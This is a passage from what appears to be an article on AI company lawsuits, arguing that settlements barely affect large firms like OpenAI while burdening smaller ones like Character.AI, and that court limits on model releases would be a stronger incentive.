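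The difference is partly due to the companies' size. If such claims took $50 million to settle, OpenAI could have earned that in less than a day at its March 2026 revenue of $2 billion a month. Character.AI would have needed more than nine months at its highest-ever revenue, and it was already losing money. A growing company can absorb a much larger settlement. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, and its valuation doubled within six months.

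This makes lawsuits a weak incentive for the richest companies unless the penalties grow with their revenue or a court can restrict what they sell. A ruling in California's case against OpenAI that stopped the company from releasing a model would matter far more to its investors than a $50 million settlement.
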